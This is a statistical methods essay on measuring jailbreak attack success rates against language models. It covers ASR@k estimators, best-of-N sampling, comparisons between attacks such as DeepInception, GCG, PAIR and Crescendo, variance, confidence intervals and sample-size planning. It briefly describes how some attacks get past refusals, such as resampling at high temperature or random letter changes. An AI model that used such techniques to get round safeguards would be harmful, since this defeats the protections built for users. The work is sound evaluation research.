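The choice of rate can also decide which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 goals from HarmBench. One was ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals when added to a request. The other changed letters and capitals at random. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per goal, but by the 15th attempt the random changes had the higher rate. After 1,000 attempts per goal, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

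### Estimating ASR@k and the all-k rate

Suppose a tester has $m$ independent conversations about one goal, and $c$ of them succeeded. The unbiased estimates for that goal are

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}} = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad \widehat{\text{ASR@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{all-}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} .$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ conversations from $m$, and $\binom{c}{k}$ is 0 if $c$ is smaller than $k$. "Unbiased" means the estimate would average to the true value over many repeats of the test. The reported rate is the average of these estimates over all goals. Feng and colleagues trace the ASR@k formula to a 2021 paper on code generation, where it estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ programs would work.

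If two of ten conversations succeed and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five conversations, and 56 of them include only failures. The other 196 include at least one success, so the estimate of ASR@5 is 196/252, or 0.78. With only two successes, no choice can include five, so the all-5 estimate is 0.

A common shortcut puts the observed rate into the formula for ASR@k. With two successes in ten conversations, this gives an ASR@5 of $1-(1-0.2)^5 = 0.67$, which is correct only if the true chance is exactly 20%. On average the shortcut is too low, because overestimating the chance raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a goal with a true chance of 20%, the true ASR@5 is 67%, but the shortcut based on ten conversations averages 59%. For the all-k rate, the same shortcut is too high on average. A goal with a true chance of 50% has a true all-5 rate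 of 3.1%, but the shortcut based on ten conversations averages 6.7%.

Another error is to apply the ASR@k formula to the overall ASR instead of to each goal. This treats all goals as equally difficult, so it overestimates ASR@k when they are not. For Target B in the table, it would give 67%, but the true value is 20%.

Estimates for individual goals are rough even when they are unbiased. With ten conversations per goal, for example, any goal with fewer than five successes adds nothing to the all-5 rate. Averages over all goals are steadier, especially if $m$ is well above $k$.

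The formulas also use all the data when k is 1. Novikova and colleagues ran five conversations per goal. Their single-conversation rates on a benchmark of 15 goals are all whole multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they used only one of the five. Averaging over all five would have given a steadier figure without running any more conversations.

No unbiased estimate exists for k greater than m, so a claim about 1,000 attempts based on 100 needs an assumption about how the $p_i$ vary. Feng and colleagues assume that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After $n$ attempts per goal, their prediction for $N$ attempts is

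$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ comes from fitting the curve to the success counts. If ASR@10 is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the predicted ASR@100 is 75%. A larger $\alpha$ means that the rate rises faster with more attempts. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the formula leaves no doubt.

Over 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per goal with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. All the attacks used single messages, so the accuracy for multi-turn attackers is unknown. The method also assumes that every goal will eventually succeed, so it could predict too high a rate if some goals never succeed against a target.

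### Why stopping at the first success loses information

Many testers save money by moving to the next goal after the first successful conversation. The log then shows when the first success came, but not how many of the $m$ conversations would have succeeded, so $c$ is unknown. (Ending a single conversation when the judge reports success does not cause this problem, because the tester can still run the remaining conversations.)

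ASR@k can still be computed for any k up to the limit, as the share of goals that succeeded within the first k conversations. This estimate is noisier than the formula above, which averages over every possible choice of k conversations. The all-k rate cannot be computed for any k above 1, because no goal can succeed more than once.

Dividing successes by conversations does not give the true ASR. For a goal with a 20% chance of success per conversation and a limit of ten conversations, that ratio averages 39%, because a success in the first conversation counts as 100%. Totaling successes and conversations across all goals before dividing can instead make the rate too low, because difficult goals use more conversations. If half the goals have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance, the true ASR is 27.5%, but the combined ratio is about 14%. Using only the first conversation on each goal gives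 an unbiased estimate of the ASR but discards the data from later conversations.

### Comparing rates that follow different rules

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is valid only if they estimate comparable quantities. In their clinical-trial analogy, comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would be unfair, however many patients took part.

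Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which the Generation Exploitation attack scored 89% and the GCG attack scored 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per goal and was judged only on the best-scoring one, while GCG drew one reply per goal. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

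The temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues separates the effect of the settings from the effect of extra attempts. They sampled 49 replies per request at each of 49 settings. ASR@49 rose with temperature even where the single-reply rate stayed flat, because repetition makes a small chance of success large. For example, a 5% chance of success per reply gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

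In another test, they sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and many others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not reliable. Some of the requests were not clearly harmful, and the earlier study reported a 31% success rate for single replies to them. The result still supports the recommendation that anyone who reports a new attack at ASR@k should show that it beats repeating the plain request k times.

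More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified requests, at temperature 0.8. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found at least one for 80% of requests, a Qwen3 judge for 50%, and an informal manual review for about 42%. With one reply per request, all three automated methods had found no successes.

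In one case from the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed a ranking. The target was Vicuna 7B, and the Qwen3 judge scored 50 goals.

| Attack | Original limits | Success rate | Revised limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes | 1 reply | 32% | 5 replies | 66% |
| Repeated rewording of the request | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

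The revised limits allow each attack at most five replies per goal. But the rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, although gaps of 32 and 50 percentage points are larger than chance would normally produce with 50 goals.

DeepInception's scores also show why the overall ASR predicts ASR@k poorly. If each reply had a 32% chance of success on every goal, at least one of five replies would succeed on about 85% of the goals. The observed rate was 66%, as expected if some goals were much harder than others.

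### The consistency metric in *The Great Pretender*

Monteuuis and colleagues use a version of the all-k rate called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a stored attack prompt as a success only if all k verdicts are "harmful". Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in their 11 configurations, and they conclude that single-verdict rates are inflated by that amount. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

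The drop alone does not show that the single-verdict rate is biased. If the chance $p$ is between 0 and 1, $p^{10}$ is smaller than $p$, so the all-10 rate would be lower even if the single-verdict rate were perfectly accurate. The single-verdict rate measures how often an attack succeeds, and the all-10 rate measures how consistently it does so. Showing bias would require comparing the verdicts with the truth, for example with human labels on the same replies.

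The results at judge temperature 0 also suggest that the consistency in question is the judge's. If so, whether a single verdict overstates or understates the harm depends on which replies the judge is unsure about. In an example from Monteuuis and colleagues, the judge always flags seven of ten replies and flags the other three half the time. The single-verdict rate averages 85%, and the all-10 rate is about 70%. The 70% is correct if the three uncertain replies are harmless, but if they are harmful, the true rate is 100% and the single-verdict rate is closer.

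So their advice to require more than five unanimous verdicts for an unbiased success rate is mistaken. The all-k rate is a reasonable way to choose stored prompts that work reliably, provided each attempt gets a new reply from the target. Measuring an attacker agent's consistency requires a whole new conversation for each attempt.

### Multi-turn attacks and repeated single messages

A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker up to ten replies, so comparing it with a single message mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of extra attempts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that multi-turn attacks do roughly as well as repeated sampling of single-turn ones.

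*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn conversations succeed more often than single-turn attacks on the same harmful requests. But it compares one conversation with one message, so it can't rule out Yang and colleagues' explanation. It also groups the requests by how many turns a successful attack needed, which may favour multi-turn attacks. The effect of extra attempts varies between attacks. When Zhang and colleagues capped retries and banned restarts, Crescendo's success rate changed much less than X-Teaming's.

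Novikova and colleagues dispute the resampling explanation. They gave every attacker at most 20 messages per conversation and found that a single R³ conversation could beat five conversations by any rival. On GPT-4o, R³ succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench goals in one conversation, while the best rival reached 15.6% in five. They claim this result for four of the six targets, but their table supports it for only three. All the rivals were multi-turn attackers, so the comparison doesn't test conversations against repeated single messages. The Crescendo rival may also have been weaker than the original, because the paper describes it as keeping no record of its refused messages, whereas the original automated version does keep one.

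The experiment with the attacker's memory is more informative. R³ succeeded on 51.1% of goals within five conversations, compared with 36.1% for a version that had the same retry limit but deleted rejected turns without remembering them. If only the number of attempts mattered, the two should have scored about the same. The size of the gap is uncertain because the figures are averages over two targets, one tested on 15 goals and the other on 90. They also don't show that an attacker needs a conversation to benefit from remembering failures, since PAIR learns from them while sending each message separately.

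A direct test would give both kinds of attack the same number of replies from the target. For example, five conversations of up to 20 messages would be compared with 100 attempts by a single-message attack, on the same goals and with the same judge. Novikova and colleagues leave such a comparison to future work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of replies would still not mean equal computation, because some attacks make many more calls to other models to rewrite and score their prompts.

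## How many conversations one success rate needs

The number of conversations needed depends on whether testers want to know how a target does on one particular list of goals or on harmful requests in general. The same success rate can serve both purposes, but its margin of error is wider for the second, and repeating the test on the same goals narrows that margin only up to a point.

### The variance formula for goals and repeats

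Suppose the attacker holds $m$ independent conversations about each of $n$ goals, and the ASR is the share of all $nm$ conversations that succeed. One verdict on goal $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the average of $m$ verdicts has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$. The ASR is the average of these $n$ goal averages, so its variance is their sum divided by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR} \mid \text{these goals}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{m} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

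Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-goal variance, averaged over the goals. The formula describes how much the ASR changes when a tester repeats the whole test on the same list.

A claim about goals in general has a second source of error, because another list might have been easier or harder. If the $n$ goals are independent draws from a large population, and the success probabilities in that population have variance $\sigma_b^2$ (the between-goal variance), then

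$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split for question-and-answer tests of language models. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for agents that use tools.

Suppose half of all goals have a 70% chance of success and the other half have 10%, like openings A and B earlier. The mean rate is again 0.40, with a between-goal variance of 0.09 and a within-goal variance of 0.15. The table gives the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ASR over many repeats of the test. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

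| Goals × conversations per goal | Total conversations | Standard error, same goals | Standard error, goals in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 5.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 2.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 125 × 2 | 250 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 250 × 1 | 250 | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |

With 50 goals, the standard error of the success rate for goals in general cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.09/50}$, or 4.2 percentage points, however many conversations the attacker holds on each goal. One conversation on each of 250 goals gives a much better estimate than five on each of 50, for the same total of 250 conversations.

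Mustahsan and colleagues explain why. If the total budget $B = nm$ is fixed, the second term is $\sigma_w^2/B$ however the budget is split, so only the first term depends on the number of goals. They calculate that 100 tasks with four trials each give a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 trials each. That assumes the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, which they call typical, although the highest ratio in their results is about 3.4. The advice hardly depends on this ratio, since the example's ratio of 0.6 still gives a 63% reduction.

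### Which claim needs which formula

The first formula suits a developer who changes a filter and reruns the same goals to see whether the success rate has moved. It also suits a company with a list of twelve actions that its agent must never take, because the company doesn't need to generalise beyond those twelve. A claim such as "this model complies with 40% of requests for help with fraud" requires the second formula, because the claim covers requests that nobody tested. Readers tend to interpret published success rates as this broader kind of claim, even when the margin of error only covers repeats on the same list.

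A tester who can't test every goal on a fixed list and tries a random half instead adds some of the between-goal variance back to the success rate. It is usually better to hold one conversation about every goal before starting second conversations.

The second formula assumes that the goals were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller describes the population of questions as hypothetical and unseen, and the population of attack goals is even more hypothetical because benchmark designers choose their goals by hand. If they favoured requests that earlier models failed on, the interval would not account for that, because it covers only the variation from random sampling.

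Goals can also come in related groups, such as one request in several languages. Goals in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula overstates the precision of the success rate. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group as the independent unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44.

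The same problem arises in the *SEA* benchmark of social-engineering attacks, by He and colleagues. It has 160 tasks in each of two languages, Chinese and English, but these come from only 40 scenarios, each at four difficulty levels. Comparing repeated runs of the full task set requires no adjustment for the shared scenarios, but making a claim about social engineering in general does.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce the number of repeats. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other probability becomes 0. This removes the within-question variance but raises the between-question variance to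 1/4, so the total with one answer per question is unchanged, and the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating questions. An attack conversation is more complicated than a single-token answer, but the same shift could happen there.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance of a single verdict that comes from differences between goals:

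$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.15} = 0.375.$$

It is also the correlation between the verdicts of two conversations about the same randomly chosen goal. If it is 1, every goal either always succeeds or never does, and a second conversation about the same goal adds no information. If it is 0, all goals are equally difficult, and a second conversation about the same goal is as useful as a first conversation about a new one.

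The effective sample size is the number of single conversations, each about a different goal, that would give the same precision for goals in general:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}} = \frac{250}{1+4\times 0.375} = 100.$$

So the 250 conversations about 50 goals give a success rate as precise as one from 100 conversations about 100 different goals. More repeats on the same 50 goals could raise that equivalent from 100 conversations to 133 at most.

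Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs on GAIA, a public benchmark whose questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, a public benchmark whose questions require finding and combining facts from several documents. They ran most of the agents 64 times per question and found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774. With 50 goals and five conversations each, the 250 conversations would estimate the success rate as precisely as about 113 independent conversations at the lowest ICC and about 61 at the highest.

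None of those tasks involves an attack, but some attack results allow a rough estimate of the ICC. If the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, the rates Nguyen and colleagues found for DeepInception (32% with one reply and 66% with five) imply an ICC of about 0.3. Crescendo's rates against GPT-4 (56.2% with one conversation and 98% with ten) imply about 0.2. Different results on one or two goals could change both estimates a good deal, but they suggest that repeats may be more useful in attack tests than in many of the tasks Mustahsan and colleagues studied.

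The ICC comes out too high when there are few trials per task. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, Mustahsan and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.648 with two trials per question, 0.587 with eight and 0.561 with 64. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean and recommend 8 to 16 trials for easier tasks and at least 32 for harder ones.

This seems to happen because they do not correct the between-task variance for sampling error, which exaggerates differences between tasks just as it exaggerates differences between openings with few replays. Adding an error of $\sigma_w^2/m$ to their 64-trial figures predicts 0.64 for two trials and 0.58 for eight, very close to what they found. In the example, the uncorrected ICC with five conversations per goal would be 0.44. With the correction, a pilot does not need 32 conversations per goal.

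The ICC can be low even when the success rate varies little from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues call single-run results for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level "essentially unreliable" because the ICC is 0.304, against 0.629 for GPT-5. But their figures imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed nearly every question, so its results differed little between questions. They do have a point in relative terms, since 4 points is a lot when GPT-4o's average score is 6.6%. Anyone planning a test needs the two variances themselves, not just their ratio.

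### Wilson intervals and resampling by goal

When every conversation is an independent draw with the same chance of success, the Wilson interval is a good default. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from $N$ conversations, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

Unlike the simpler interval $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, the 95% Wilson interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it still has a sensible width when nearly all conversations fail. For 20 successes in 50 conversations, the Wilson interval runs from 27.6% to 53.8%.

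If the 50 conversations are about 50 different goals, that interval is right for goals in general. It is somewhat too wide for repeats on the same goals, because it includes the differences between goals. Estimating how much too wide would take more than one conversation per goal.

The Wilson formula gives too narrow an interval when several conversations about each goal are counted as independent results. Some testers run each of 50 goals with five seeds and treat the 250 goal-seed pairs this way. If 100 of them succeed, the interval is 34.1% to 46.2%. But the pairs aren't independent, because five conversations about a goal with a 10% chance of success will mostly fail, and five about a goal with a 70% chance will mostly succeed. In the example, an interval that narrow would contain the true rate for goals in general only about 78% of the time, instead of 95%. Using the effective sample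 size of 100 in the Wilson formula gives 30.9% to 49.8%, which is about right.

Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula, $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(nm)}$, as their standard error, although it contradicts the variance formula later in their paper. Their published intervals are much wider than this formula would produce. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, the pooled formula would give a margin of 1.4 points, but they report 8.7. Calculating the margin from the spread of the 53 question averages does give 8.7, so they probably used the correct method for their results.

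The correct method is to calculate a success rate for each goal, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide it by $\sqrt{n}$. In the example, the variance of the observed rates with five conversations per goal is $0.09 + 0.15/5 = 0.12$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.12/50}$, which is again 4.9 points.

Resampling by goal, a form of the bootstrap, gives nearly the same answer without a formula:

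1. Draw 50 goals at random from the 50 tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all five verdicts for each goal drawn, and calculate the ASR.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, and he is right for a simple attack success rate (ASR). The bootstrap is more useful for rates with complicated formulas, such as ASR@k. When goals come in related groups, the tester should resample whole groups rather than individual goals.

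For a claim about only these 50 goals, the tester keeps all of them and resamples the conversations within each. With $m$ conversations per goal, this understates the variance by a factor of $(m-1)/m$. The standard error comes out as 2.2 points instead of 2.4 with five conversations per goal, and as zero with one. For a claim about goals in general, resampling both the goals and the conversations within them overstates the variance, because it counts the within-goal variance twice.

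All these intervals assume independent conversations. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, shows how that assumption can fail. He had four language models each attack a deliberately insecure server 100 times. These runs were attempts to hack ordinary network services rather than conversations, but the same statistics apply. One database exploit worked in 69 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs, giving a Wilson interval of 59.4% to 77.2%. But the model's provider had a capacity failure during those runs. The exploit worked in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50, both outside the interval.

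### Three seeds, five trials, 30 runs

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, but whether three are enough depends on how many goals each seed covers. With the example's variances, three seeds on their set of 10 prompts would give a standard error of 7.1 points for those prompts and 11.8 points for prompts in general. On a benchmark of 100 goals, the standard errors would be 2.2 and 3.7 points. Averaging three runs always reduces the run-to-run standard deviation by a factor of 1.7, which may be far too little or more than necessary.

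Mustahsan and colleagues say that running five or more trials per task makes an estimate substantially more stable. In the example, going from one to five conversations on each of the 50 goals cuts the standard error of the success rate on those goals from 5.5 to 2.4 points. The standard error of the success rate for goals in general falls only from 6.9 to 4.9 points.

Thirty is a common minimum sample size in introductory statistics because averages of about 30 well-behaved data points roughly follow a normal curve. The rule isn't based on how precise a success rate should be. For a single goal with a 50% success rate, 30 conversations give a Wilson margin of about 17 points either way. If "30 runs" means 30 passes over 50 goals, the total is 1,500 conversations, and the success rate has a standard error of 1 point for those goals and 4.4 points for goals in general. Most of the extra conversations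 would be more useful if they tested new goals.

Erdem's 100 runs reduce the margin to about 10 points near a rate of 50%. He gives about 3 points at a rate of 5%, but the Wilson formula gives 4.5. He chose 100 runs to limit cost and time, but a survey he cites found that earlier studies of AI hacking typically ran each model only one to ten times. With ten runs, the margin at a rate of 50% is 26 points, so such studies can show that an attack is possible but give only a rough estimate of how often it works.

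### 384 attacks repeated 50 times each

The replay experiment by Freenor and colleagues, with 384 written attacks sent 50 times each, looks like a much more careful design. The number 384 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 points, assuming a rate of 50%:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.$$

This formula assumes one verdict per attack, so 384 verdicts would have given them the 5-point margin. They also considered repeating each attack 384 times, which would have required 147,456 verdicts, but settled on 50 repeats, mainly to save computation.

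The 50 repeats add little precision to the overall success rate. In this design, the written attacks take the place of the goals. If the variances were the same as in the example, the 95% margin would be 4.9 points with one verdict per attack and about 3 points with 50. If the 19,200 verdicts each came from a different attack, the margin would be 0.7 points.

However, their main aim was to find out which attacks were strong, and that does require repeats. Even 50 repeats is not many for a single attack, since the margin is 13 points at a true rate of 50%. Freenor and colleagues report that their estimates had converged at 50 repeats and that more made a negligible difference. That is plausible for the many attacks that almost never worked, but for an attack that works half the time, another 50 repeats would typically move the estimate by about 5 points.

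Copying the 384-by-50 design for a multi-turn attacker would usually be a mistake. It would take 19,200 full conversations, and for estimating an overall success rate, nearly all of them would be better used on new goals or not run.

### The three-run stability check in *SEA*

He et al. ran most of their social-engineering tests once. To check that single runs were stable, they repeated a small part of the benchmark three times, with three targets and two conditions. The Social condition was at level 2, where the target can still verify the attacker's story. The Agent Expense condition, which involves the agent's own spending money, was at level 4, which includes an accomplice. They do not state how many tasks each condition included, but only a few task counts fit the reported averages and standard deviations.

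| Target | Condition | Mean ASR | Standard deviation | Successes per run that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Social | 53.3% | 11.5 | 4, 6 and 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent Expense | 33.3% | 0.0 | 2, 2 and 2 of 6 |
| GLM-5 | Agent Expense | 11.1% | 9.6 | 0, 1 and 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent Expense | 38.9% | 9.6 | 2, 2 and 3 of 6 |

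The benchmark has ten tasks for each combination of domain and level across both languages, so ten is the expected number for the Social condition. It is unclear why the check seems to have included only six of the Agent Expense tasks.

With so few tasks, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 or 17 points. The standard deviation of 0.0 for GPT-5.4 is not good evidence of perfect stability, because three runs would produce identical totals about one time in 15 even if each of the six tasks had a one-in-three chance of success.

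Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation. If the run totals follow a normal curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. An observed value of 5.8 points is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 3 to 36 points. Ten runs would narrow the interval to 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

He and colleagues conclude that the full benchmark is large enough to keep its overall rates stable even though results on single tasks vary. They are probably right, but the formula is better evidence for this than the check. The within-goal variance can't exceed 0.25, so the success rate from a single run over the 160 tasks in one language has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.25/160}$, or 4 points. The six conditions together suggest a within-goal variance of only about 0.05, which would give a standard deviation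 of about 2 points. Results at each difficulty level rest on only 40 tasks per language, so the upper limit rises to 8 points and a single run is much less reliable.

Three runs can be quite informative if the tester keeps the verdict for every goal, because 50 goals with three verdicts each give 50 separate measurements of how much outcomes vary, while the run totals give only three numbers to compare. In the example, where the true run-to-run standard deviation is 5.5 points, an estimate based on the 50 measurements would usually fall between about 4.7 and 6.3 points.

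The run totals can still be used to check the goal-by-goal estimate, which assumes that nothing affects a whole run at once. If the totals vary much more than the estimate predicts, a condition that affects whole runs, such as the capacity failure in Erdem's study, may have changed between runs.

### Planning a test from a pilot

A small pilot can provide estimates of both variances. It needs at least two independent conversations per goal, and its goals should be a random sample of those in the main test, drawn as whole groups if the goals are related. If the attacker carries memory from one goal to the next, $m$ has to be the number of complete campaigns.

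Suppose a pilot covers 20 goals with five conversations each, with these invented results:

| Successes out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The overall rate is 40 out of 100. The tester first estimates the within-goal variance from the observed rates $\hat p_i$:

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i) = 0.16.$$

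The factor $m/(m-1)$ corrects for the small number of conversations, as in Miller's version of the calculation. The variance of the 20 observed rates, $s^2$, is 0.118. Subtracting the sampling error gives the between-goal variance:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{m} = 0.118 - \frac{0.16}{5} = 0.086.$$

If the result is negative, the tester uses zero. Both estimates are rough. With 20 goals like those in the example, the estimate of between-goal variance would typically be off by about a quarter, so planning for a somewhat larger value is sensible.

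The next step depends on the claim. For a fixed list of goals and a 95% margin of $e$, the total number of conversations is

$$nm = \hat\sigma_w^2\left(\frac{1.96}{e}\right)^2.$$

A margin of 5 points requires 246 conversations, or about five for each of 50 goals. A margin of 2 points requires more than 1,500. Giving extra conversations to the goals with the most uncertain outcomes would help only slightly. In the example, the best possible split would reduce the variance by 4% compared with an equal split.

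For goals in general, the number of goals is

$$n = \left(\hat\sigma_b^2+\frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)\left(\frac{1.96}{e}\right)^2.$$

A margin of 5 points requires 378 goals with one conversation each, or 182 goals with five each. Even with unlimited conversations per goal, it requires 133 goals. A tester with a benchmark of 100 goals therefore has to find more goals, accept a wider margin or limit the claim to those 100 goals.

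New goals can be expensive. He and colleagues needed about an hour to design each task, and at that price a few repeats per goal are worthwhile. If a new goal costs as much as $c$ conversations, the best number of conversations per goal is about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

With the example's variances and $c = 15$, that is five conversations per goal. If the goals already exist and adding them takes no extra work, one conversation per goal is best for estimating the overall rate, but estimating the two variances separately requires a second conversation on at least some goals.

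The tester should fix these numbers before the main test, because stopping as soon as the rate looks good tends to produce a rate that is too favourable. After the test, the tester should calculate the published margins from the full data, which give better estimates of both variances than the pilot did.

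## How many conversations it takes to compare two models or to claim a rate near zero

A difference between two success rates is harder to measure than either rate alone, because both have chance error. If each rate has a margin of error of 5 percentage points and the errors are independent, the difference has a margin of about 7 points. A claim that a rate is close to zero is also hard to support, because a rare success may not have occurred yet.

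### Statistical power

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A two-sided test at the 5% level is positive when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, so it gives a false positive 5% of the time when the two models are equal. Testers usually aim for 80% power, which means they miss a real difference of that size one time in five.

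Suppose two models have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every conversation is independent and about a different goal. The number of conversations per model is then about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

| True success rates | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 |
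| 40% and 30% | 353 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,470 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

Halving the gap between two models' attack success rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. Many attack tests use 100 goals or fewer, with one conversation each. If the true rates are 40% and 30%, a test with 100 conversations per model has only a 32% chance of detecting the difference. The observed gap would have to reach about 13 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true gap of 10 points.

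Two models may still differ even if a test finds no significant difference between them. If 40 of 100 conversations succeed against one model and 38 of 100 against the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +16 percentage points. A developer claiming that an update did no harm should report that interval.

### Testing both models on the same goals

The numbers above assume that each model faces its own random set of goals. If both face the same $n$ goals, an unusually easy set raises both rates, and much of that shared error cancels in the difference. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances of success on goal $i$ against models A and B, with $m$ conversations per goal for each model. The observed difference $D$ between the two rates has variance

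$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{nm}, \qquad \sigma_\delta^2 = \sigma_{b,A}^2+\sigma_{b,B}^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(p,q).$$

Here $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of $p_i - q_i$ between goals, and the other symbols are the within-goal and between-goal variances for each model. The covariance is large when the same goals are hard for both models. The formula has no covariance term when each model is tested on a separate set of goals.

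For example, suppose half of all goals have a 70% chance of success against A and 55% against B, and the other half have 10% and 5%. The average rates are 40% and 30%. The difference between the models is 15 points on the easier goals and 5 on the harder ones, so $\sigma_\delta^2$ is only 0.0025. With separate sets of goals, the corresponding variance is 0.1525.

| Design, for 80% power | Goals per model | Conversations per model |
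|---|---|---|
| Separate goals, 1 conversation each | 353 | 353 |
| Same goals, 1 conversation each | 236 | 236 |
| Separate goals, 5 conversations each | 167 | 835 |
| Same goals, 5 conversations each | 49 | 245 |

Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed by a third with one conversation per goal, and by about 70% with five. It also makes repeated conversations about the same goal much more useful. They are a poor substitute for new goals when estimating a single success rate, but in this paired comparison 49 goals with five conversations each work almost as well as 236 goals with one each, which helps anyone with a benchmark of 50 goals.

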